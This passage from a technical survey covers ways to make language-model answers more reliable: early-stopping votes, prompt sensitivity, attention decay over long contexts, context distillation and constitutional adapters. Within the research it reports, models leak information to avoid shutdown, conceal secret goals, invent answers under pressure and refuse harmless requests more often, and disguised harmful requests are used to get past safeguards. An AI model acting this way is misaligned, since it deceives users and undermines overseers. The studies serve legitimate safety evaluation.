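The gain from using the probabilities of all four options, instead of only the chosen letter, depends on how widely the model spreads its probability at the end of its reasoning. If every chain puts all its probability on one option, the other numbers add no information. ASC-D's reported saving of 46% to 96% over earlier rules that also limit errors comes from a test that artificially flattened the model's answer probabilities. At the model's natural settings, ASC-D certified the most common answer within 128 samples 90.8% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B, against 89.3% for a version of CITE, though the gap was 19 points for a small Llama model. The rule allows at most a 5% chance of missing the model's most common answer, but that answer can be wrong, and only about 72% of the answers returned in the flattened test were correct.

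### What each method needs, and how long the user waits

Many commercial interfaces withhold token probabilities, which rules out some of these methods. ReASC's confidence score uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step, so it can't be computed exactly from an interface that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Funnel of Thoughts uses only text, but it needs access to the model's reasoning, which some providers hide, and a way to interrupt that reasoning.

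| Method | What it changes | Token probabilities | Samples in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Consistency | Stops when the leader looks safe | Not needed | Only in batches |
| CISC | Weights finished answers | Needed for its best version | Yes |
| ReASC | Weights answers and stops early | Needed | Only in batches, after the first |
| Funnel of Thoughts | Ends hesitant chains | Not needed | Yes |
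| CITE | Stops with an error limit | Not needed | Only in batches |
| ASC-D | Uses the probability of each option | Needed | Only in batches |

Sampling one answer at a time saves tokens but can lengthen the wait. Under Adaptive-Consistency, GPT-3.5 needed an average of ten samples instead of 40. If each sample takes three seconds, ten in sequence take 30 seconds, while 40 in parallel take about three if the hardware can run them all at once. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite this delay as one reason few developers have adopted such methods.

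Sampling in batches avoids most of the delay of generating answers one at a time. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which Kim and colleagues also tested, samples answers in groups of four, which a program can generate at once, and stops when all four in a group match. On GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B, it saved 60%, only two percentage points less than checking after every answer.

### Why four out of four is not 100% confidence

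A rule that stops sampling once answers agree will often end on a run of matching answers. Suppose a model answers 1869 in 70% of samples and 1867 in the rest, with a cap of ten samples. Under the Adaptive-Consistency stopping rule, 25% of runs end after four matching answers, giving an agreement rate of 100%. If every run takes ten samples, only 3% are unanimous. Early stopping also raises the average agreement rate from 71% to 77%, but the bigger problem is that the highest rates no longer identify the questions on which the model is most consistent.

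Four matching samples are the same evidence whether or not the program would have stopped there, but it is a mistake to report their 100% agreement as if it came from a long run. Under the stopping rule's own uniform prior, the expected share of the model's samples that give the leading answer is $(4+1)/(4+2)$, or 0.83, after four matches. The 0.969 that triggered the stop is the probability that the actual share is above one half. The chance that the answer is true could be far lower than either number, as the confident errors in Ding's audit show.

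The other methods also distort the agreement rate. When ReASC accepts a single answer, there is no agreement to measure. When it weights votes, the total is no longer a count of samples. Funnel of Thoughts removes the chains with the most hesitation, so agreement among the rest probably overstates how consistent the model is. The main results for these methods and for Adaptive-Consistency cover accuracy and computation, not whether the agreement rate is still calibrated after stopping.

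CITE comes closest to a correction, because its lower bound on the target answer's share stays valid whenever sampling stops. At the 5% level, the bound can be at most $(0.05/3)^{1/4}$, or about 0.36, after four matches out of four, and at most 0.71 after twelve out of twelve. The bound applies only to a target chosen in advance, so a program can't use it for whichever answer leads once the votes are in. A developer could instead take the first answer as the target and count only later samples. Even then, the bound would describe how often the model gives that answer, not how often such answers are right.

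To get calibrated confidence from a vote that stops early, the developer has to recalibrate the scores on questions with known answers, using the same stopping rule. A developer without an answer key could still stop the vote early but take the confidence from a method that doesn't count votes on the live question, such as BASC's single-answer score. That score still estimates agreement rather than truth.

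## How results change with the model, the wording and the conversation

A developer who pays for extra samples or critique steps usually relies on a gain that someone else measured with a different model, a different prompt and a short conversation. Changing any of these can shrink the gain or turn it into a loss, even if the developer keeps every part of the scaffold.

### The model and the task

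In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, Jerge and Evans (2025) surveyed evaluations of such methods and found that they used many different models and benchmarks, which makes the published gains hard to compare. They then tested six methods on a range of models and benchmarks: self-consistency, chain of thought, debate among several copies of a model, and three ways of organising reasoning into steps or branches (ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts). Methods that substantially improved weaker models often failed to make stronger models more reliable.

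Every method also lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark, according to Jerge and Evans's summary of the results. All six helped on average on GSM8K and on a document-merging task. On every other benchmark, at least one method made at least one model worse. That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because chance alone could produce many of these losses. With six methods and, say, five models, each benchmark has 30 combinations. If each combination had a 5% chance of showing a loss through bad luck, 79% of benchmarks would have at least one loss.

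Part of the reason, as with critique, is that a better model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones. This helps explain published gains that look contradictory. *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) reports that voting raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points over a single greedy answer, while self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own answer, added little. Loo's 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on HotpotQA by 0.4 points. Neither figure is very useful for predicting the gain for a different model on a different task.

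Calibration also varies with the model. Across eleven models, Lyu and colleagues found that agreement between samples was better calibrated in larger models. But in Ding's audit, the largest GPT-4.1 model had the worst calibration error on GPQA. Developers therefore can't assume that an agreement threshold set on one model will suit the next version.

### The wording of the prompt

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce different answers from a model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on training models to be less sensitive to phrasing, reports other researchers' measurements of this effect. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as spacing, capitals and separators, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and 45 points higher with its best.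 The 70-billion-parameter model was slightly more sensitive than the 7-billion one, with a standard deviation across prompts of 15.6 points against 13.3.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that were at the frontier at the time, and reports substantial prompt sensitivity even in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are newer than Llama 2.

Sadrieh's own experiments, on four models from two families, suggest that searching for the best wording is partly the wrong approach, because one wording was rarely the best or the worst on every example. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, and on two language-understanding tests it was above 70%.

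In an invented example of an interaction between wording and question, a model answers four questions under two wordings. It gets questions 1 and 2 right under both, question 3 right only under wording A, and question 4 right only under wording B. Both wordings score 75%, so comparing averages shows no difference, even though the wording determines which of questions 3 and 4 the model answers correctly.

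Remedies at inference time fall into three groups in Sadrieh's account, and each has a recurring cost:

- **Calibration** corrects a bias in the model's answer probabilities. One method replaces the question with "N/A", records which answers the model still favours, and adjusts its probabilities to cancel the preference. The developer has to estimate the correction again for each new setting.
- **Prompt search** tries many wordings and keeps the one that scores best. The developer has to repeat the search whenever the task changes.
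- **Aggregation** puts each question to the model in several wordings and combines the answers, which multiplies the number of calls for every input.

If most of the variability comes from the interaction between wording and question, searching for one best wording can't remove it, because the wording that works best overall will still be the wrong choice for some questions. Aggregating answers across wordings can remove it, but this is the only one of the three approaches that multiplies the compute needed for every question.

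Self-consistency in its usual form doesn't do this job. It repeats one prompt, so it averages out the random draw and leaves the effect of the wording untouched. Suppose a model answers 1869 to the Suez Canal question in 90% of samples under half of the possible wordings, and in 20% under the other half. If a developer draws $k$ samples from each of $m$ wordings, the variance of the estimated share of 1869 answers is

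$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{mk}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between wordings, here 0.1225, and $\sigma_s^2$ the average variance between samples under one wording, here 0.125. Ten samples from a single wording give a standard error of 0.37. One sample from each of ten wordings gives 0.16, for the same ten calls.

The confidence score changes too. When all ten samples use the same wording, they will mostly agree, and the answer will look secure whether they agree on 1869 or another year. When the samples are spread over ten wordings, the votes will split, which better reflects what the model knows. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes a similar measure, which checks whether an answer stays the same when the context changes.

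### A system prompt that helps one task

Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem because a system prompt that works well on one task may not work well on another. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, tests this on forecasting events and reviewing academic papers. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning, and distinguishes this from honesty. The researchers ran a range of system prompts on about ten models and averaged each prompt's accuracy over the models. The prompts' accuracy on one task had zero correlation with their accuracy on the other.

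On forecasting alone, the choice of prompt had a moderate effect. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, and from 0.20 to 0.27 across eight models that differed roughly a hundredfold in size. (Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.) According to the post, the effect of prompt design is about 30% of the effect of scaling, but that compares the best prompt with the worst. A developer who starts with an average prompt would gain roughly half as much by switching to the best one, and some of that gain could be luck.

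The post's summary nevertheless calls system prompt design the only intervention that works robustly across different aspects of truth-seeking. The two claims can both be true if a different prompt helps with each aspect, but the developer would then still have to choose and test a prompt for every task. The post describes itself as stage-setting and not conclusive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into a forecasting test in many ways, and that good scores on past questions may not carry over to real forecasting.

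### Instructions that forbid doubt

A constitution often appears in the same system prompt as business instructions, and the two can conflict. For example, a principle may require the model to admit when it is unsure, while a business instruction requires a direct answer every time.

An experiment self-published on an online forum tested this with eight models and 5,470 evaluations. Most of the questions were about places that don't exist, so the only good reply was to say that the place doesn't exist or to admit not knowing. The table gives the share of replies that did not invent an answer.

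| Instruction in the system prompt | Replies without an invented answer |
|---|---|
| None about answering | 87.6% |
| Try to answer even if uncertain | 90.7% |
| Answer directly and never admit ignorance | 64.7% |
| Always answer and never refuse | 53.7% |
| Answer or face replacement | 51.5% |

Nearly all of the fall came with the third and fourth instructions. The author concludes that the ban on expressing uncertainty caused it. That is plausible, but the third instruction also introduced the demand for direct answers, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

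Models varied widely around these averages. Under the fourth instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still never invented an answer, and GPT-4o did so in 4.4% of replies. The rate of invented answers fell from 98.3% to 31.1% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 97.8% to 35.6% for Mistral Large. The largest reported drop, from 100% to 14.3% for Qwen 2.5-72B, deserves little weight because rate limits left that model with 70 replies across all conditions, and the 14.3% could be a single reply out of seven.

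Adding three earlier turns of correct answers to real questions changed the result by only 0.6 points. The author takes this as good evidence that several turns of pressure add nothing, and says the test would have detected a true effect of five points about 80% of the time. If the replies are treated as independent, the figure is closer to 43%, and the author's correction for multiple comparisons lowers it further. The earlier turns were also ordinary questions and answers, so this condition did not test the pressure of a user rejecting the model's "I don't know" three times in a row.

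When the prompt also asked the model to reflect on whether it was being pushed to fabricate, the share without an invented answer rose from 53.7% to 73.0%. This reversed a little over half of the drop caused by the fourth instruction. The change was a single added question rather than a full critique loop, but it suggests that a check can partly offset a bad instruction.

The post is much weaker evidence than a reviewed paper, though its author has published the data and code. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the experiment, and the same model got a perfect score. The author responds that a fixed text-matching rule scored the replies and that the other findings hold without Claude. That rule agreed only moderately with a language model acting as judge (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a smaller test on medical, legal and technical questions, agreement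 fell to 0.08, and five different models all scored exactly 57.1%, which suggests very few replies per model. The main pattern is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages and the ranking of models between the extremes may not be reliable.

Before adding a critique step to make a model admit doubt, a developer should check whether another instruction in the prompt tells it not to.

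### The length of the conversation

An instruction at the top of the prompt can also lose influence as text piles up behind it. To write each new token, the model gives every earlier token $i$ a weight that depends on a relevance score $s_i$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Attention weights add up to 1, so adding tokens to the conversation tends to leave less weight for the constitution. If all scores were equal, a 1,000-token constitution would get half the weight after 1,000 tokens of conversation and 1.5% after 65,536. If each constitution token got 20 times the weight of a conversation token, the constitution's share would still fall from 95% to 23%. Attention in real models is more complicated, with different weights in every layer, but earlier research has found that attention to the system prompt decays over long dialogues.

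Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, a system prompt that either summarised Claude's constitution or focused on preventing misuse. They then inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses before the final request. The requests were harmful and disguised to get past the model's training, and the score was the share that the model did not usefully answer. Both prompts raised the score when there was no filler, but their benefit shrank as the filler grew, and eventually the model scored lower with a system prompt than without one. Constitutional adapters, which are small sets of added parameters trained on documents that illustrate the constitution, remained effective at every length because they act at every token position.

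Lowet and Kurzeja attribute the decline to fading attention, but that can't explain all of it. If an instruction lost all its influence, the model would score the same as it does without one, not lower. The unprompted score also changed, from 44.8% with no filler to 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with 65,536, so long text affects the model in other ways too. Three-quarters of this model's layers use linear attention, which doesn't follow the formula above, so larger models with a different design may keep following instructions for longer.

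Refusing harmful requests also differs from being honest. In a test closer to honesty from the same work, an AI auditor held conversations of up to fifteen turns with the model, and another model scored its misbehaviour from 1 to 10. The constitutional prompt improved the score for reinforcing a user's delusions by 1.3 ± 1.4 points, and the score for deferring to users against the model's better judgement by 0.1 ± 2.1. Neither improvement is clearly different from zero, but with ten scenarios for each behaviour, the margins are wide enough that a useful effect is still possible.

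A critique loop may work better than a system prompt in long conversations, because it can restate the principles for each answer. Voting across samples lacks this advantage, since every sample starts from the same long conversation. Moving the constitution to the front of Reflect's rating prompt would help with caching but might lose the critique loop's advantage. No experiment described here has tested this tradeoff.

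### What a fair test varies

A test that uses one model, one prompt and one short context measures the scaffold under those conditions only. In Lowet and Kurzeja's results, which prompt worked better depended on how the requests were disguised. When requests were rephrased in the past tense, the misuse prompt improved refusals by 23.7 points and the constitutional prompt by 10.8. On another kind of disguised request, the constitutional prompt did better, improving refusals by 43.2 points compared with 20.5 for the misuse prompt. Results also varied with the random seed, as three copies of one type of adapter, trained identically apart from the seed, improved refusals on that second kind of request by 12.2, 30.1 and 51.4 points.

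Testing every combination of conditions soon requires a very large number of answers. Three models, ten paraphrases, four tasks, three context lengths and three seeds make 1,080 combinations. At 100 questions each, that is 108,000 single answers, or over a million if each question takes a vote of ten. Drawing a combination at random for each question instead gives an average over all the conditions with about as many answers as an ordinary test. The scaffold and the plain model should get the same draws, since a favorable paraphrase can easily improve results more than the scaffold does.

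Lior and colleagues give a method for estimating how many rewordings of a prompt are needed for a meaningful result. The basic calculation uses the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts. For Llama-2-70B-chat this was 15.6 points, so estimating its average accuracy to within 5 points takes $(1.96 \times 15.6 / 5)^2$, or about 38 prompts. For a less sensitive model, with a standard deviation of 5 points, four prompts are enough.

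The developer should also choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. If ten prompts are all truly 70% accurate and each is tested on 100 questions, with independent errors, the best will score about 77% by luck alone. A scaffold whose prompt was chosen and scored on the same questions would then seem to have gained seven points.

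## What remains when the scaffold is removed

Prompting and sampling don't change a model's weights, so if a developer removes the constitution, the critique step and the vote and starts a new conversation, the model goes back to answering as it did before. No experiment is needed to show this. The conversation has to be new because the model can imitate revised answers that remain in the chat.

A gain can remain after the scaffold is removed only if the developer trains it into the weights, usually by having the model answer with the scaffold and then training it to give those answers without it. The developer then has to measure how much of the gain is left to know whether they can stop making the extra calls.

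### The removal test

The test needs four scores, one for each combination of training and scaffold. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports all four for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 medical exam questions. The scaffold was a system prompt written for the task.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 79.2% |
| After training | 77.1% | 75.0% |

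Retention is the share of the scaffold's gain that remains after training, with the scaffold gone:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{trained score without scaffold} - \text{baseline}}{\text{untrained score with scaffold} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{77.1 - 65.8}{79.2 - 65.8} \approx 84\%$$

With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, and a two-point change in the trained score moves retention by 15 points. The ratio is also useless when the scaffold barely helped, and the raw scores are then more informative. Qwen3-8B scored 71.2% on the same questions without a prompt, 71.4% with one and 69.3% after training, which gives a retention of −950%.

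Any fine-tuning can change a model's score, so a careful developer also trains a copy of the model on answers written without the scaffold. Otherwise, the developer may credit the scaffold with an improvement that came from extra training on the task.

### Reflect's answers as training data

Each time Reflect revises an answer, a developer can save the draft and the better version as training data. Bell and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1-mini, the twelve-principle constitution and a set of real chatbot prompts. They trained one copy of the model on 1,664 revised answers by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. They trained another on 1,364 pairs of draft and revision by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one.

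| GPT-4.1-mini | Mean conformity score, out of 5 | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no constitution | 1.68 | baseline |
| Untrained, constitution in the prompt | 4.55 | |
| Untrained, full Reflect loop | 4.65 | |
| Fine-tuned on revisions, no constitution | 4.60 | 98% |
| Preference-trained, no constitution | 1.70 | 1% |

The retention figures, including the 98%, may be only approximate, because the scores come from two separate experiments that may have used different prompts. The scores with the constitution and with Reflect come from 500 SafeRLHF prompts. For the other three, Bell and colleagues name the constitution but not the test prompts. Still, the rise from 1.68 to 4.60 is far too large for a change of prompts to explain.

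Most of the gain that remained without the scaffold probably came from the constitution itself. Putting the constitution in the prompt accounts for 2.87 of the 2.97 points between the baseline and Reflect, and critique adds the last 0.1. The fine-tuned model scores 4.60, about halfway between the draft written with the constitution in the prompt and the full Reflect loop. Those two scores have margins of around ±0.02, but the fine-tuned model's score has no published margin, so it is unclear how much of critique's own contribution remained.

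This may also explain why preference training achieved so little. The model wrote both answers in each pair with the constitution in context, so both already contained the humour, the poetic framing and the seven generations. Preference training teaches a model the difference between two answers, which here was small. The learning-rate multiplier was also much lower, at 0.1 compared with 2 for supervised fine-tuning. This result therefore doesn't show that preference training can't make a model internalise a constitution. Pairing the revised answer with one written without the constitution would be a fairer test.

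Bell and colleagues also put the fine-tuned models back inside Reflect and found that they could do worse there than an ordinary model. They give no figures, but suggest that the models had learned the form of a good answer, including mentions of the principles by name, without always learning the substance. The self-rating step would then approve a weak draft, and the critique would never run. Even when the critique did run, a draft that almost conforms may be harder to criticise than one that plainly doesn't.

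Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, it also makes the 98% less convincing. As Bell and colleagues acknowledge, the judge that produced the 4.60 probably favours answers that name each principle. A model that had learned to name the principles would therefore score well with the judge for the same reason that it passed the self-rating.

### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt the way it behaved with the prompt. Constitutional AI did something similar in 2022 by training a model on the final revisions without the principles and critiques.

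Training on finished answers uses only the words that the model happened to choose. Newer methods use all of its probabilities. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, known as on-policy distillation, one training step runs like this:

1. The student, which is the model in training, answers a question without the prompt.
2. The teacher, usually an untrained copy of the same model, reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer. At each point in the answer, it computes probabilities for the next token.
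3. The training program adjusts the student's weights so that its own probabilities move towards the teacher's.

If $x$ is the question and $c$ the prompt, the quantity to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the teacher, whose prompt tells it to check dates carefully, gives 1869 a probability of 0.8 and 1867 a probability of 0.2 as the year the Suez Canal opened. If the student gives each year 0.5, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.22. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

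In principle, this preserves uncertainty better than training on finished answers, because the student learns to assign 1867 a probability of 0.2. A single training example that reads "1869" contains no information about 1867.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of them. The content task is to classify posts as harmful or harmless. The retention figures are calculated from the scores.

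| Model and task | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, prompt | Trained, no prompt | Trained, prompt | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 112% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, content | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, content | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 98% |
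| Qwen2.5-7B, content | 66.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 60.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.8 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 52% |

When the prompt had raised accuracy by ten points or more, training kept at least three-quarters of the gain. The three lowest retention figures come from prompts that had raised accuracy by less than four points, where a one-point change in accuracy shifts retention by about 30 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run, so a different random seed could give different numbers.

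Training can also damage abilities that the prompt did not affect. As Llama-3.1-8B trained on only the medical questions, its accuracy at classifying harmful content fell substantially. A prompt does no lasting damage, because deleting it restores the model's original behavior.

### When the old prompt comes back

Restoring a prompt after training it into the weights lowered accuracy in eight of the 14 combinations and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Wang and colleagues call this context-induced degradation.

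Llama-3.2-3B had the worst result on the medical questions. After training, it was right 74.8% of the time without the prompt and 65.3% with it. It answered 63.1% of the questions correctly both ways, so adding the prompt turned right answers wrong on 11.7% of the questions and wrong answers right on 2.2%. The model used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

Chance plays a larger part in the study's text games. In FrozenLake, a small navigation puzzle, restoring the prompt lowered the trained model's win rate from 63.8% to 52.6%. This drop is better evidence of harm than the 41.2% of earlier wins that became losses, because the model samples its moves and played each game only once under each condition. At a 52.6% win rate, about 47% of the earlier wins would have become losses even if the two results were independent.

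Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which compares the student with the teacher only when the student has no prompt, so training doesn't control what the student does when the prompt is present. As the weights change, the student's response to the prompt can drift until the prompt no longer helps. The fine-tuned models that did worse inside Reflect may have a related problem, although Bell and colleagues put the constitution in half of the training prompts partly to prevent it.

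The proposed remedy, No-Context Anchoring, penalizes differences between the student's probabilities with and without the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions, it raised accuracy with the prompt from 65.3% to 75.3% and cut the share of spoiled answers from 15.7% to 1.6%. That share fell in 12 of the 14 combinations.

The remedy, anchoring, keeps the prompted model close to its unprompted behaviour, which can lower performance if the prompt still helps. In one version of FrozenLake, the trained model won 86.5% of the time with its prompt and 73.4% without it. With anchoring, its win rate with the prompt fell to 70.1%.

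A developer can run into this by accident when one team trains the constitution into the model and another leaves it in the system prompt, or when a customer adds a similar instruction. The safest course is to test the trained model both with and without the old prompt, which takes one more evaluation run.

### Whether to leave the scaffold in the training examples

Training examples can include the scaffold or leave it out. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) provides evidence on this choice from an honesty experiment.

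Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange, the model gives a right or wrong answer, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies correctly. They then gave the trained model a secret goal in each of four longer tasks, such as booking American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When asked directly, the trained model admitted to having a secret goal almost every time, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. The untrained model always denied having one. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none.

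The trained model did this with no honesty prompt and against an explicit instruction to conceal. Li and colleagues also repeated the training with three different system prompts in the examples and removed them before the test:

- **A narrow honesty prompt** told the model to admit factual errors. The trained model then revealed no details of its secret goal in two of the four tasks, or in three when it also had an innocent cover story to offer.
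- **A broad honesty prompt** described an assistant of uncompromising honesty. The model revealed more than it did after training without a prompt in two of the four tasks.
- **A prompt forbidding admissions** increased what the model revealed in one task.

Li and colleagues suggest that, with the narrow prompt, the model was already following an instruction to admit mistakes, so training put little pressure on the weights to change. Removing the prompt also removed much of the behaviour. The broad prompt may instead have encouraged the model to treat each admission as part of a general character, but they describe those results as mixed and recommend testing prompts case by case.

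The same researchers found that the admissions had to match what the model believed. They collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the model's later honesty about secret goals disappeared when they trained it to call those answers false, which was accurate, but much of it came back when they trained it to call them true, as it apparently believed. This supports the distinction between honesty and accuracy, since training the model to describe its answers more accurately made it less willing to confess.

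A drawback of the training was that the model followed the system prompt less often when a user's instruction conflicted with it, 61% of the time compared with 72% before. A model that is less obedient to its system prompt will also be more willing to ignore an order to keep a secret, so some of the new candour may come from disobedience. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed but was not the main cause.

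Evidence from software agents also favours deleting the scaffold. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of agents that had loaded a written guide, called a skill, before starting a task. They removed the guide and every mention of it, kept the agents' actions, and trained Qwen3-8B on the result. A judge compared the trained model's work with the original model's on tasks without a guide available.

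| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Change in quality, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Still tries to load a general guide | Loads a specialised guide when one is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Guides left in | +0.42 | 44.5% | not reported |
| Guides removed | +1.23 | 2.6% | 13.2% |
| Guides removed, plus some intact examples | +1.00 | 19.5% | 52.6% |

The model learned to look for guides when they were left in the training examples. After they were removed, it learned to do the work itself, but it also stopped loading specialised guides that contained information it couldn't have learned. Adding one intact example for every four edited ones fixed this but lost some of the quality gain. The paper's abstract lists a 54.4% improvement for this final version, but in the results table that figure belongs to the version without intact examples, and the final version's improvement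 is 42.8%. A developer who trains a constitution into a model and still wants it to follow new principles at inference could try the same mixture.

Deleting the scaffold works only if the remaining text makes sense without it. A revised answer from Reflect does, because it is an ordinary reply, but an agent's recorded actions may depend on tools that it will no longer have. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded the model working with only a basic command line, rather than inside their scaffold of tools, rules and stored experience. A separate reviewing agent, which had read the scaffold's guidance, corrected the model's proposed actions before they ran. The model then trained on the corrected actions and never saw the guidance.

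Across spreadsheet work, app use and chemistry, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 23.3% of tasks by itself, 41.7% with the scaffold, and 44.3% after training, with the scaffold removed. The gain after training was 114% of the gain from the scaffold, and the trained model used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task. In a comparison of training data, the reviewed recordings produced 30% success, while the alternatives, which included recordings made inside the scaffold, produced 3% to 15%.

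Retention above 100% means that training added something the scaffold had not supplied. This probably came from the reviewing agent, which could adapt its corrections to each situation, unlike the scaffold's fixed rules. Ye and colleagues measured task success, so their result is evidence that training can replace a complicated scaffold, but it is not direct evidence about honesty.

### Constitutional adapters

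Fine-tuning all the weights is hard to undo. Lowet and Kurzeja tested a middle course, constitutional adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that leave the original weights unchanged. The adapter for a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 2,000 by 2,000, it holds four million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4, the rank they used, holds 16,000.

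The training text did not come from the model's own scaffolded answers. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents, totalling 45 million tokens, in which an AI assistant gives difficult advice or an AI character in a story acts on Claude's constitution. It wrote a matching set from a handbook on careful work that contained nothing about values. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first:

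$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

$C$ is the constitution, $K$ is the control handbook, and $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. Setting $\alpha = 0$ restores the original model, so a developer can remove the adapter as easily as a prompt.

A removal test needs a control because training can have side effects unrelated to the constitution. Here, training on the control's careful-work documents made Qwen3.5-4B easier to talk into harmful answers, even though the documents contained nothing harmful. Without the subtraction, this side effect would have hidden part of the constitution's benefit. Against attacks spread over several turns, the constitution adapter alone raised the share of attacks that failed by about 15 percentage points, and the version with the control subtracted raised it by about 30. System prompts raised it much less.

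In a simulated office where the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown, the adapters almost eliminated leaking. They also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and reduced its scores on coding and tool use. Lowering $\alpha$ leads to fewer needless refusals but loses some of the protection.

These gains can't count as retention in the strict sense. A much stronger model wrote the training documents, so the small model may have gained abilities or knowledge through the adapter that no prompt could have elicited from it. The results also concern refusals and misconduct more than truthful answers.

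### Training on majority answers

A developer can try to keep the benefit of a vote in the same way. The model answers each training question many times, a program finds the most common answer to use in place of an answer key, and the developer trains the model to give that answer on the first attempt.

In the ideal case, training makes the model give its majority answer every time, so a single sample keeps all of the accuracy gained by voting. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with two possible answers each. On half of them, 90% of its samples agree, and the majority is right 90% of the time. On the other half, 60% agree, and the majority is right 60% of the time. Before training, a single sample is right 67% of the time on average, and a majority vote over very many samples is right 75% of the time. After fully successful training, a single sample is also right 75% of the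 time.

The confidence score does not survive.

| | Vote before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Average agreement rate | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Before training, the agreement rate was perfectly calibrated and gave some guidance about which answers to check. After training, the samples agree unanimously on every question, including the 25 the model gets wrong. The right answers to those 25 questions used to appear in some samples but no longer do, so a later vote can't recover them. Real training would be less extreme, but it would push the model in this direction.

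Developers can filter out some errors by training only on questions with high agreement, but others remain. In the example, a cut-off of 80% removes the less certain half of the questions and leaves five wrong answers among the other 50. The filter can be much less reliable on harder questions. In Ding's audit, nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong, so training on them would teach the model many of its own mistakes.

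A model trained on wrong majority answers would still be honest in the narrow sense, since the majority answer is a fair guide to what the model already represents as true. But it would become more firmly wrong, and the user would have fewer signs of the error because there would no longer be occasional samples that disagree with the majority.

Pres and colleagues, whose consistency covers agreement between answers to related prompts, recognise a similar danger. A model that gives the same reply to everything is perfectly consistent, so they combine the consistency goal with ordinary training on correct data:

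$$\max_\theta \bigl[\,L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\bigr]$$

Here $L$ rewards agreement with known answers, $\phi$ rewards consistency, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for the purpose. If a model already tends to agree with the user, making it more consistent can strengthen that tendency.

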